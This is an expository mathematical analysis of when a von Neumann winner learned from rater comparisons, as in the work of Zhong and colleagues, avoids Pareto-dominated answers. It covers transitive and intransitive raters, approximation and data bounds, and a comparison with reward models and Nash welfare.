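F is increasing and F(0) = 1/2, so N_m(x,y) ≥ 0 means that r(x) ≥ r(y). Subtracting r(z) from both sides gives r(x) − r(z) ≥ r(y) − r(z). Because F is increasing, it follows that N_m(x,z) ≥ N_m(y,z), as the condition requires.

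The proof works for any increasing F with F(0) = 1/2, not only the logistic function. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls this wider family linear stochastic transitivity. It includes Thurstone's model, which uses the normal distribution.

Some strongly transitive raters fit no model that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Shah and colleagues describe someone who compares four cars that get 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. The more economical cars are also more comfortable. If two cars differ by at least 10 kilometres per litre, this person always picks the more economical one, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some randomness. The person picks car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8. In a model based on score differences, the gap between cars 1 and 2 would be larger than the gap between cars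 3 and 4, so the gap between cars 1 and 3 would also be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. But the person picks car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8 and car 2 over car 4 every time, so no such model can reproduce these choices, although the theorem still applies to this rater.

### Why indifference has to be consistent

The function F must be strictly increasing. Shah and colleagues define strong transitivity through an underlying order of the alternatives and allow F to be flat in places. Their definition therefore includes raters who notice only differences above a certain size. For example, a rater might be unable to tell b from a, or a from c, but always prefer b to c because those two are further apart. The condition of Zhong and colleagues excludes this rater, because when a rater is indifferent between two alternatives, the condition applies in both directions, so the two must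 do equally well against every third alternative.

The exclusion is necessary. In this invented example, rater 1 is a Bradley–Terry rater with the order c, a, b, and rater 2 notices only the difference between b and c.

| Margin | a against b | b against c | c against a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Rater 1 prefers a to b and rater 2 is indifferent, so a dominates b. But the averages form a cycle, and the rule for three alternatives gives b a probability of 5/12. Both raters satisfy Shah and colleagues' definition, so that definition would not be enough for the theorem.

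### Raters who are only weakly transitive

Suppose a rater picks c over a 90% of the time, a over b 90% of the time and c over b only 60% of the time. The margins are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The majority choices give the ranking c, a, b, so the rater is weakly transitive. But moderate and strong transitivity both require a margin of at least 0.8 for c over b, so the rater satisfies neither.

This rater fails the theorem's condition. The rater clearly prefers a to b, so a should do at least as well as b against c, but b beats c 40% of the time and a beats c only 10% of the time. This matters for efficiency because a policy that has to compete against c can do better with b than with a, even though the rater prefers a to b in a direct comparison.

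*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses the same three probabilities and suggests that they may arise because the rater finds c and b hard to compare, even if c is much better. For example, someone choosing between health insurance plans may know that one plan is better in most respects and still make mistakes when the plans differ in many ways. A choice probability close to 50% can therefore come from a difficult comparison as well as from two options of similar value.

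Si also proves that no mixture of people who each choose by a single scale of value can produce this pattern, even if their scales differ. If a group acting as one party shows this pattern, at least some members must find some pairs harder to compare than their values alone would explain.

Milder failures can come from disagreement alone. In a snack experiment by Clithero that Si analyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. Strong transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 84%. But Si shows that a population of perfectly consistent people could produce these numbers:

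| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's |

These people all meet the theorem's condition as separate raters but fail it as a single party, even though the party's majority preferences contain no cycle.

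## Why transitive raters secure the guarantee

The efficiency guarantee is Theorem 4.3 of Zhong and colleagues. It assumes that every rater is strongly transitive, so that if a rater likes x at least as much as y, then x does at least as well as y against every third alternative. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned lottery p̂ is τ-approximately ex-post efficient, where τ is at most a constant times

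(A · log(2MSA²/δ) · √(C*/n))^(1/2)

The symbols are those of Theorem 4.1, which establishes that p̂ is an ε-approximate winner. Apart from constants, the expression is just √ε.

The only property of p̂ that the proof of Theorem 4.3 uses is that it is an ε-approximate winner. If the raters are strongly transitive, any such winner gives little probability to a Pareto-dominated alternative. This would also hold for a policy that a developer reached by self-play, as long as no other lottery beats it by an average margin of more than ε.

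### Moving probability from b to a

Suppose a dominates b. Let p′ be the lottery that matches p̂ except that it produces a whenever p̂ would produce b. The proof computes p′'s gain against p̂.

1. Every rater likes a at least as much as b, so strong transitivity gives N_m(a,x) ≥ N_m(b,x) for every rater m and every alternative x.
2. Averaging these inequalities over the raters gives N(a,x) ≥ N(b,x) for every x. In the table of average margins, each entry in a's row is at least as large as the entry below or above it in b's row. Since at least one rater strictly prefers a, the average margin γ = N(a,b) is positive.
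3. A lottery has margin 0 against itself, so the margin of p′ over p̂ comes entirely from the probability that moved:

   p′ᵀNp̂ = p̂(b) · (the sum over x of p̂(x) · (N(a,x) − N(b,x)))

   The term for x = a is p̂(a) · γ, because N(a,a) = 0 and N(b,a) = −γ. The term for x = b is p̂(b) · γ. By step 2, none of the other terms is negative, so the gain is at least p̂(b) · γ · (p̂(a) + p̂(b)).
4. No lottery beats p̂ by more than ε, so this quantity is at most ε. Dropping p̂(a) leaves γ · p̂(b)² ≤ ε, or

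   p̂(b) ≤ √(ε/γ)

For example, suppose a lottery produces a 30% of the time and b 20% of the time, with γ = 0.5. Replacing b with a gains at least 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, however the other half of the probability is distributed. This lottery therefore can't be an ε-approximate winner for any ε below 0.05.

For an exact von Neumann winner, ε is 0 and b gets no probability. *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (Fishburn, 1984) covered this case long before the work on language models. It builds a lottery from paired-comparison votes and shows that the lottery never selects a Pareto-dominated alternative. Zhong and colleagues say their proof follows a similar result of Fishburn's, which they extend to a lottery that is only approximately a winner because the developer learned it from limited data.

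### What transitivity adds

Replacing a dominated alternative b with an alternative a that dominates it seems like an obvious improvement. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) uses this replacement to explain ex-post efficiency. If a lottery can produce b, then after the replacement there is some chance that all voters prefer the new lottery's outcome to the old one's.

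But the von Neumann winner depends on the average over all pairs of draws. When one answer is drawn from p′ and another from p̂, the answer a that replaced b may be compared with some other answer c. If a beats b but does much worse than b against c, the replacement can lose more against c than it gains against b. Strong transitivity rules this out for each rater separately.

If raters judge lotteries by the expected margin between them, the von Neumann winner is Pareto efficient even when the raters are intransitive, meaning that no other lottery is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. The 2015 paper by Aziz and colleagues proves that, for preferences of this kind, a lottery is Pareto efficient exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the raters' preferences with positive weights. The theorem doesn't assume transitivity, and the von Neumann winner maximises the sum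 with equal weights.

Transitivity ensures that raters' agreement about two answers extends to the two lotteries. For a strongly transitive rater m, the margin of p′ over p̂ is at least p̂(b) · (p̂(a) + p̂(b)) · N_m(a,b). If every rater accepts a in place of b, this bound is never negative, so every rater also accepts p′ in place of p̂. Without transitivity, raters can agree about the answers and still disagree about the lotteries.

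### Why a Condorcet cycle does no harm

Step 2 averages inequalities that hold for each rater, so it doesn't require the average margins to be transitive. It still works, for example, in the first section's three-person cycle with the added answer d, where the average margins are not transitive. With the original answers relabelled, the three rankings are abcd, bcda and cdab, from best to worst, and everyone ranks c above d. The table below gives the average margin of each row alternative over each column alternative.

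| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| b | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| c | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | 0 |

Although a, b and c form a cycle, the rows for c and d are as the proof requires. The two alternatives do equally well against a and b, and c does better in the two remaining columns.

The lottery that gives a, b and c a probability of 1/3 each ties with each of them and beats d by 1/3, so it is a von Neumann winner. It is also the only one. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) cites a theorem that there is exactly one maximal lottery when the number of voters is odd and they all have strict preferences.

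The winner excludes d even though d beats a by two votes to one, and a, b and d form a second cycle with the same margins. If c were unavailable, the winner would give a, b and d a probability of 1/3 each. Once c is available, that lottery loses to c by 1/3. Replacing d with c produces a lottery that beats the original by 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/9, which matches the formula in step 3.

Other ways of using majority votes can select d, even when the raters are transitive, as they are here. Suppose a developer runs a knockout in which the winner of each vote faces the next answer. If b meets c first, b wins, then a beats b, and d beats a. The knockout selects d, although all three raters prefer c to d. So transitive raters are not enough for efficiency, and the guarantee also depends on how the von Neumann winner combines their margins.

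### The margin between a and b

The proof in Appendix C.2 of Zhong and colleagues moves probability in the same way. At the end it keeps only the term γ · p̂(b)², then substitutes the formula for ε from Theorem 4.1. The constant in the theorem's statement, which hides γ, is therefore √(8/γ). This is about 2.8 if every rater always prefers a, about 28 if γ is 0.01 and about 89 if γ is 0.001. (The appendix has 2MSA² inside the logarithm where Theorem 4.1 has 4MSA². Since ε is the same quantity in both places, this looks like a slip, and it makes little difference to the bound.)

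The guarantee has to depend on γ. With only two alternatives, a lottery that gives b probability x loses to a by γx, so if γ is no larger than ε, always producing b is an ε-approximate winner. The bound √(ε/γ) reaches 1 when γ = ε, so no proof could extend the guarantee to smaller margins without using more information about the algorithm.

A small γ does limit the average margin that the raters give up when the policy produces b instead of a. This average is γ · p̂(b), and the bound implies that it is at most √(εγ). It therefore never exceeds √ε, however small γ is.

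Often more than one alternative dominates b. The bound holds for each of them, so the largest margin gives the strongest bound. Suppose b is a slightly clumsier version of a, and every rater finds a third answer c clearly better than both. The tiny margin between a and b then does not matter, because N(c,b) gives a much stronger bound on p̂(b). The bound is weak when every alternative that dominates b is only barely better.

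The same argument also gives a limit on the total probability of dominated alternatives, which the definition of τ leaves open. Instead of replacing one dominated answer, replace all of them at once, each with an answer that dominates it. The gains add up, so

the sum over dominated b of γ_b · p̂(b)² ≤ ε

where γ_b is the margin by which the replacement beats b. If there are K dominated alternatives and every γ_b is at least γ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their total probability to √(Kε/γ). Take the earlier case of 1,000 dominated answers with τ = 0.001. The limit on each answer allows them to take up the whole lottery. But if every rater always prefers the replacements, τ = 0.001 corresponds to ε = 0.000001, and the total can't exceed about 3.2%. Zhong and colleagues do not state this stronger version, though it needs no further assumptions.

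### Can the square root be improved?

The bound on p̂(b) shrinks only with the square root of ε. An example shows that no bound depending only on ε and γ can be better. Suppose 51 raters rank c first, then a, then b, and 49 raters rank a first, then b, then c. Everyone prefers a to b, so γ = 1. A majority prefers c to each of the others by a margin of 0.02, so the von Neumann winner always produces c.

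Now consider a lottery that produces b with probability 0.0196 and c with probability 0.9804. Its margins against the three alternatives are:

- Against a, it gains 0.9804 × 0.02 from c and loses 0.0196 from b, so it is almost exactly even.
- Against b, it is ahead by about 0.02.
- Against c, it loses 0.0196 × 0.02, or about 0.00039.

The lottery is therefore an ε-approximate winner with ε of about 0.00039. The theorem's bound on the probability of b is √0.00039, or about 0.0198, and the actual probability is 0.0196. The gap is smaller when the majority is narrower. With 501 raters against 499, the same construction gives b a probability of 0.001996, and the bound is 0.001998.

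This works because a and b both barely matter to the contest. When the lottery produces b instead of c, it does only slightly worse against c, because c's lead over b is small. It does much worse against a, but a small probability of b is enough to use up the lottery's narrow advantage over a. The lottery can therefore waste some probability on b without giving any rival a large gain.

For any fixed group of raters, however, the √ε bound is looser than necessary once ε is small enough. In this group, every lottery loses to c by 0.02 times the total probability it gives a and b, so an ε-approximate winner can give b a probability of at most 50ε. This bound is tighter than √ε when ε is below 0.0004. At ε = 0.000001, for instance, it limits b's probability to 0.00005, while √ε limits it only to 0.001.

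A result in Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013), in *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, makes it possible to extend this to other groups. There is always a von Neumann winner p* that strictly beats every alternative that no winner uses. When the raters are strongly transitive, no winner uses a dominated alternative b, so p* beats b by some positive margin λ. And p* doesn't lose to any other alternative, so its margin over p̂ is at least λ · p̂(b). Since that margin can't exceed ε,

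p̂(b) ≤ ε/λ

This bound shrinks in proportion to ε. But λ depends on the whole table of margins, and a developer can't infer it from the raters' agreement about a and b. In the example with 100 raters, λ is only 0.02 even though everyone always prefers a to b.

In column a of the table, the dominating answer a does at least γ better than b, so the true winner p* must beat b by at least γ · p*(a). If p* often produces a, λ therefore can't be very small. In the four-alternative example, the winner produces c a third of the time, so an ε-approximate winner gives d a probability of at most 3ε. The square root therefore matters mainly when the winner rarely or never produces the answer that everyone prefers to b.

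### How much data the bound requires

Since ε shrinks as n^(−1/2), the bound on p̂(b), which depends on its square root, shrinks as n^(−1/4). Halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, and reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many. Solving for n gives

n = 64 · A² · log(4MSA²/δ)² · C* / (τ⁴ · γ²)

With three raters, three alternatives, one prompt and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 7.68. To guarantee that b gets at most 10% when every rater always prefers a, ε must be at most 0.01, and each rater must supply about 3.4 × 10⁸ · C* comparisons. The table gives the requirement for other values as a multiple of C*.

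| Largest allowed probability of b | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.4 × 10⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁷ |
| 10% | 3.4 × 10⁸ | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1% | 3.4 × 10¹² | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |

If one answer beats both others and the comparisons are spread evenly over the three pairs, C* is 3. The 10% guarantee then needs about a billion comparisons from each rater for a single prompt, about 100,000 times the number of pairs in the MultiPref dataset.

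The algorithm can need far fewer comparisons per rater than the billion the formula gives. Suppose all three raters always follow the ranking a, b, c, and each compares every pair k times. Their answers never vary, so the estimated margins are exactly right, and only the confidence bonus the algorithm subtracts, √(15.4/k), can keep it from choosing a. Once k reaches 16, the bonus is below 1, so a still beats both other answers after the subtraction and the algorithm chooses it every time. That takes 48 comparisons from each rater.

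The square root accounts for only part of this gap. For these raters λ is 1, so under the bound ε/λ, ε needs to be 0.1 instead of 0.01, which cuts the requirement by a factor of 100, to about ten million. The rest of the gap comes from the formula for ε, which has to cover noisy raters and unfavourable tables of margins.

The formula requires even more comparisons when raters are noisy. In the two-rater simulation by Zhong and colleagues, the dominated answer a3 loses to a1 by an average margin of only 0.28. The formula would require about 12 billion comparisons from each rater to limit a3's probability to 10%. Yet the algorithm assigns a3 zero probability when given the true margins and the bonus for only 400 comparisons.

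The bound requires raters to compare fewer pairs, because C* depends only on pairs that include an answer the true winner uses. In the group of 100 raters, the winner always produces c, so the data must cover c against a and c against b. Because the raters are strongly transitive, the theorem then limits the probability of b even if no rater ever compared a with b.

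## How intransitive raters break the guarantee

Zhong and colleagues moved beyond reward models partly because an individual's preferences can be intransitive, citing psychological experiments that Amos Tversky published in 1969. Theorem 4.1 still applies when raters are intransitive, so the lottery their algorithm learns is still an approximate von Neumann winner. But the efficiency guarantee can fail. One rater with circular preferences can be enough to make the winner produce b even when every rater prefers a to b.

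### One circular rater among three

In this invented case, each of the three raters always makes the same choice when shown the same pair. Rater 1 ranks the answers a, b, c, and rater 3 ranks them c, a, b. Rater 2 prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

| Margin | a against b | b against c | c against a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

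Everyone prefers a to b, so a dominates b. Nothing dominates a or c, because rater 1 ranks a first and rater 3 ranks c first. So a lottery is ex-post efficient here if it never produces b.

The average margins form a cycle, so each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. This gives a and b a probability of 1/5 each and c a probability of 3/5. We can check that no answer beats this lottery:

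- Against a, it gains 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5 from c and loses 1/5 from b.
- Against b, it gains 1/5 from a and loses 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5 from c.
- Against c, it gains 1/15 from b and loses 1/15 from a.

It ties with all three, and it is the only von Neumann winner. The policy produces b 20% of the time.

The proof for transitive raters fails at its first step, which requires that, for every rater, a does at least as well as b against every third answer. For rater 2, a always loses to c and b always beats c, so their margins against c are −1 and 1. Raters 1 and 3 don't offset this difference, because each of them treats a and b alike in comparisons with c. On average, a loses to c by 1/3 and b beats c by 1/3.

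Suppose we now replace b with a, as the proof does. The new lottery produces a with probability 2/5 and c with probability 3/5. Its margin over the old one is

1/5 × (2/5 × 1 − 3/5 × 2/3) = 0

What the replacement gains against a and b, it loses against c. Raters 1 and 3 each prefer the new lottery by 0.08, but rater 2 prefers the old one by 0.16. The new lottery isn't a von Neumann winner either, since c beats it by 2/15. (Whether rater 2, who prefers the old lottery, has any complaint about the 20% is a separate question.)

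Rater 2 could restore efficiency by changing just one choice. If rater 2 preferred c to b, all three raters would have rankings and the winner would always produce c. If rater 2 instead preferred a to c, the winner would always produce a.

Even weak circular preferences break the guarantee. If rater 2 has a margin of m at each step of the cycle, the winner gives b a probability of m / (2 + 3m). At m = 1, this is the 20% above. If rater 2 follows the cycle only 51% of the time, m is 0.02 and b gets almost 1%.

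More data would not help. As the number of comparisons grows, the estimated margins approach the true ones, so the learned lottery approaches the only winning lottery, which gives b a probability of 20%.

### The same policy from consistent people

A developer can't detect this problem by looking at the policy. A lemma in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that raters with transitive preferences can produce any skew-symmetric table of rational margins, up to a positive scale factor. This scaling doesn't affect the von Neumann winner, so whenever a group that includes intransitive raters has rational margins, some group of raters with transitive preferences has the same winner.

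Five people with transitive preferences can produce the same winner as the three raters above. Two rank the answers a, b, c, two rank them c, a, b, and one ranks them b, c, a. Their average margins are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, in the same proportions as the three raters' margins of 1, 1/3 and 1/3, so the winner again gives b a probability of 20%. But one of the five people ranks b first, so no answer dominates b and the policy is ex-post efficient.

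The size of the average margins sometimes reveals an intransitive rater. For a strongly transitive rater, the three margins around a cycle never add up to more than 1:

N_m(a,b) + N_m(b,c) + N_m(c,a) ≤ 1

If a rater's order is a, b, c, the negative margin of c against a is at least as large in size as either of the other two margins, so it cancels at least one of them. The same holds for the orders b, c, a and c, a, b. In the three remaining orders, at most one margin is positive. The three margins of a rater who satisfies the condition therefore sum to at most 1, and if the average sum across raters is above 1, at least one rater violates the condition. For the three raters, the average sum is 5/3. An average sum of 1 or less doesn't show that every rater satisfies the condition, because the preferences of intransitive raters can cancel out.

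Grouping the same five people into parties can make the policy inefficient. Suppose three of them, one with each ranking, form a single party, and each of the other two is a party of one. The party of three has circular preferences like those in the first section, with a margin of 1/3 at each step. The average margins over the three parties are 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9, and the winning policy gives b a probability of 1/9. This probability is lower than before, but every party now prefers a to b on balance, so a dominates b and the policy is inefficient.

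### Raters whose majority choices form a ranking

The guarantee can also fail when no rater has circular preferences. In the next example, rater 1 is the weakly transitive rater described earlier, who picks c over a 90% of the time, a over b 90% of the time and c over b only 60% of the time. Rater 2 has the same pattern with a different ranking, picking a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% and a over c only 60%.

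| Margin | a against b | b against c | c against a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rater 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Rater 1's majority choices give the ranking c, a, b, and rater 2's give a, b, c. Both raters clearly prefer a to b. Yet the winner gives b a probability of 0.3 / 1.4 = 3/14, or about 21%, which is slightly more than in the case with a circular rater.

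The cause is again that b does better than a against c, by 0.6 for each rater, although both raters prefer a to b.

Moderate transitivity isn't enough either. Suppose rater 1 still picks c over a 90% of the time but picks each of them over b only 60% of the time. Rater 2 picks b over c 90% of the time and a over each of the others 60% of the time. Both raters are now moderately transitive, because the margin between each rater's first and last choice equals the smaller of the other two margins. The average margins are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so the winner gives b a probability of 3/8. This is higher than before because the raters' preference for a over b is weaker. The margins add up to only 0.8, so the violation can't be detected from the sum around the cycle.

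If raters are weakly transitive, the developer can restore the guarantee by replacing each rater's margin with 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer the rater picks more often. Zhong and colleagues do not discuss this simple remedy. Each rater then has a strict ranking, possibly with ties, and so meets the theorem's condition. The replacement doesn't change which answers dominate which, so the new von Neumann winner never produces a dominated answer. In both examples above, the new average margins are 1, 0 and 0, and every winner excludes b.

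This remedy discards information about how decisive each preference is, and if the data are noisy, it can turn a rater's 51% preference into a full vote for the wrong answer. It also doesn't help with raters whose majority choices are circular.

### How much damage a few raters can do

With a small change, Zhong and colleagues' proof for transitive raters also limits the damage when only some raters violate the condition, though they do not derive this limit. Let a dominate b with an average margin of γ, let κ be the share of raters who violate the condition, and let p be an exact von Neumann winner that gives b positive probability.

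1. For a rater who meets the condition, N_m(a,x) − N_m(b,x) is never negative. For one who violates it, the difference can be as low as −2, since margins run from −1 to 1. Averaging over the raters gives N(a,x) − N(b,x) ≥ −2κ for every x.
2. Let s = p(a) + p(b). Replacing b with a gains γs from the comparisons with a and b, and loses at most 2κ(1 − s) from those with other answers. The total change is p(b) times the difference, so it is at least p(b) · (γs − 2κ(1 − s)).
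3. No lottery beats an exact winner, so this quantity can't be positive. Since p(b) is positive, γs ≤ 2κ(1 − s), which gives

   p(a) + p(b) ≤ 2κ / (γ + 2κ)

With one circular rater among three, κ is 1/3 and γ is 1, so the limit is (2/3) / (5/3) = 2/5. The winner gives a and b 1/5 each, which reaches the limit. If 5% of raters violate the condition and everyone always prefers a to b, the limit is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1%. The table shows how the limit changes with κ and γ.

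| Share of violators | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 5% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 1/3 | 40.0% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

The figures for small γ look alarming, but the average margin that the raters give up, γ · p(b), is always less than 2κ.

The limit is tighter if the violations are mild. If, for every rater, a does worse than b by at most d against any third answer, we can replace 2κ with κd. In the weakly transitive example, κ is 1 because both raters violate the condition, d is 0.6 and γ is 0.8. The limit is 0.6 / 1.4 = 3/7, which again equals the winner's total probability on a and b.

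A small share of violators does this much damage only when the other raters are closely divided. Take 1,000 raters, of whom 50 have the circular preferences of rater 2 and the rest rank the answers either a, b, c or c, a, b:

| Raters ranking a, b, c | Raters ranking c, a, b | Circular raters | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475 | 475 | 50 | 4.5% |
| 451 | 499 | 50 | 8.9% |
| 440 | 510 | 50 | 0 |
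| 510 | 440 | 50 | 0 |

If either camp outnumbers the other by more than 50, the circular raters can't complete the cycle, so one answer beats both others and b gets zero probability. If the lead is exactly 50, two answers tie. Halpern and colleagues note that the maximal lottery is unique for a generic table of margins, but ties like this can produce several. The limit applies to each of these lotteries.

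Other raters can also offset the violators. A rater who ranks the answers a, c, b places c between the other two, so a's margin against c is 2 higher than b's, which cancels the effect of one circular rater. Adding one such rater to the original three changes the average margins to 1, 0 and 0, and no winner then produces b. In general, b gets no probability if, for each other answer, at least as many raters always place it between a and b as violate the condition. This protection is likely to be weak when a and b are nearly identical, since few raters would place anything between them.

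With limited data, the learned lottery is only an ε-approximate winner. The same argument then gives

p(b) ≤ (κ + √(κ² + ε(γ + 2κ))) / (γ + 2κ)

With no violators, this is the bound √(ε/γ) from the theorem's proof. At γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 10% with no violators and 15.1% with 5% violators. Collecting more data lowers ε, but with 5% violators the bound never falls below 9.1%.

### In what sense transitivity is necessary

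Zhong and colleagues call transitivity necessary for their theorem and support this with an example in which every rater always prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. The von Neumann winner gives each answer a probability of 1/3, even though a dominates b. The example proves that the theorem would be false without some restriction on raters' preferences.

Efficiency often holds even when a rater is intransitive. If rater 3 in the first example also ranked the answers a, b, c, then a would beat both others on average, so the winner would always produce a despite rater 2's circular preferences. If two raters' preferences run around the same cycle in opposite directions, they disagree about every pair, so no answer dominates another and every lottery is ex-post efficient.

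But a stronger claim than the example supports is also true. For any rater who violates the condition, there is a group made up of copies of that rater and some transitive raters in which the winner produces a dominated answer. To prove this, we pick three answers that show the violation and call them a, b and c. The rater likes a at least as much as b, but the rater's margin for a against c, which we call α, is lower than the margin for b against c, which we call β. We can then build the group as follows:

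1. Take k copies of the rater, where k is larger than 1/(β − α). The interval from −kβ to −kα is then longer than 1, so there is a whole number D strictly inside it.
2. Add raters who rank the answers a, b, c and raters who rank them c, a, b, at least one of each, so that the number of raters with the ranking a, b, c minus the number with the ranking c, a, b is D. All of these raters prefer a to b, so a dominates b.
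3. Add up the margins over the whole group. A rater with the ranking a, b, c adds 1 to the total for a against c and to the total for b against c. A rater with the ranking c, a, b subtracts 1 from both. The totals are therefore kα + D, which is negative, and kβ + D, which is positive.
4. On average, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. In such a cycle the winner gives every answer positive probability, including b.

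If there are more than three answers, the added raters rank all the others below a, b and c. We then add equal numbers of raters with each of the two rankings until a, b and c each beat every other answer on average. This leaves the totals in step 3 unchanged, so the winner still mixes a, b and c.

For the weakly transitive rater who ranks the answers c, a, b, α is −0.8 and β is −0.2. Two copies are enough, and D must lie between 0.4 and 1.6, so it is 1. We don't need a rater of each kind here. Two copies of the rater and one rater with the ranking a, b, c have total margins of 2.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the winner gives b a probability of 3/19, or about 16%.

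Suppose a developer accepts raters with any strict ranking, plus some other types of rater, in any numbers. The von Neumann winner is then certain to exclude dominated answers for every possible group of them only if all the other types are strongly transitive. The theorem's proof shows that this condition is also sufficient. So no weaker condition that the developer could check one rater at a time would give the same guarantee.

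A weaker condition on the group as a whole could be enough. The proof only requires that, whenever a dominates b, the average margins satisfy N(a,x) ≥ N(b,x) for every x. A developer could check this directly from estimated margins, even if some raters are intransitive.

### A cycle that every rater shares

In the example where every rater has the same circular preferences, averaging their identical margins gives the same result as having a single rater. Here a dominates b, b dominates c and c dominates a. An ex-post efficient lottery would have to give all three answers a probability of zero, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1. No rule, including the von Neumann winner, can therefore be ex-post efficient in this example.

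When raters are strongly transitive, dominance can't form a cycle, because if a dominates b and b dominates c, then a also dominates c. Any finite set of answers therefore includes at least one that no other answer dominates.

Allowing small probabilities hardly helps with the shared cycle. At least one of the three answers must have a probability of 1/3 or more, so no lottery is τ-approximately ex-post efficient for any τ below 1/3. The von Neumann winner achieves τ = 1/3 when the three margins are equal, but its largest probability exceeds 1/3 when they are unequal. With the margins of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 from an earlier example, it gives c a probability of 0.6.

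A rater like this can still have a favourite lottery. If the rater compares lotteries by their expected margin, no lottery beats the von Neumann winner, even though each answer it can produce loses to some other answer. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) cites Hugo Sonnenschein's general result from 1971 that continuous and convex preferences have a best element even if they are intransitive. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) also allows people to compare lotteries in pairs, without requiring each lottery to have its own utility. It shows that only one anonymous rule meets its version of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining preferences, and that this rule's top choices are the maximal lotteries. This supports the von Neumann winner without relying on ex-post efficiency.

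Adding one transitive rater makes efficiency possible again, but the winner doesn't achieve it. Suppose nine raters share the cycle and a tenth ranks the answers a, b, c. Then c no longer dominates a, so always producing a is ex-post efficient, and no other lottery is. The average margins are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 0.8 for c over a. The winner therefore gives a and c a probability of about 36% each and b about 29%, so it produces a dominated answer, b or c, about 64% of the time. But always producing a would lose to c by a margin of 0.8, because nine of the ten raters prefer c to a.

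## Reward models and general preference models compared

A reward function cannot represent a circular preference, so a developer who worries about intransitive raters might go back to reward models in one of two ways. Ordinary RLHF fits one reward to all the raters' pooled comparisons. The developer could instead fit a separate reward to each rater and combine them with a welfare function, which turns the raters' rewards into one score for each policy. Both methods differ from averaging the raters' margins, which uses no rewards.

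### Separate rewards and Nash welfare

Zhong and colleagues analyse a separate reward for each rater in the first half of their paper. Each answer has d known numerical features, for example the representation that a pretrained model computes just before its final output. A rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features plus a fixed constant, and the rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. The weights differ between raters but all lie in a common space of only r dimensions. Everybody's comparisons help to locate that space, so only r numbers per rater have to be estimated from that rater's own comparisons.

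Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Estimate the common space and all the raters' weights together, by maximum likelihood.
2. Around each rater's estimate, form a confidence set of weights that the data do not rule out.
3. Score every policy by the lowest Nash welfare it could have if the true weights lay anywhere in those sets. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the raters' expected rewards.
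4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

(Nash welfare and Nash learning share only a name.)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C · √((r² + d · r² · log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n)

where C measures how well the data cover the features of the best policy's answers. The large number d appears divided by the number of raters M, which is the benefit of learning the common space jointly.

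Under the geometric mean, multiplying all of one rater's rewards by ten doesn't change which policy wins, so nobody gains influence by using a larger scale. But adding a constant to the rewards can change the winner. Suppose answer x is worth 4 to one rater and 1 to another, and y is worth 2.2 to both. The products are 4 and 4.84, so y wins. Add 10 to every reward and they become 154 and 148.84, so x wins. No amount of comparison data can determine which constant is right. Zhong and colleagues fix one in advance and state that all their guarantees are conditional on it.

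### Theorem 3.7

A policy is τ-approximately Pareto efficient if no other policy gives every rater at least as high an expected reward and gives some rater at least 1 + τ times as much. By Theorem 3.7, the policy learned by this method has this property with probability at least 1 − δ, where τ is at most a constant times M times the bound above.

The factor M is expected because Nash welfare is a geometric mean. If one of 24 raters gains 10% and the others' rewards stay the same, Nash welfare rises by only 0.4%. A policy can therefore be within 0.4% of the best Nash welfare even when another policy would give one rater 10% more and the others no less.

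This notion of efficiency differs from the ex-post kind because it averages over prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts. At 999 of them the policy gives an answer worth 10 to every rater, but at the remaining one it gives an answer worth 5 when another is worth 10. Correcting the mistake raises every rater's average from 9.995 to 10, or about 0.05%, so the policy passes for τ = 0.001 even though it always gives a dominated answer at that prompt. Theorem 4.3, the guarantee for averaged margins, applies at each prompt separately and would eventually exclude that answer.

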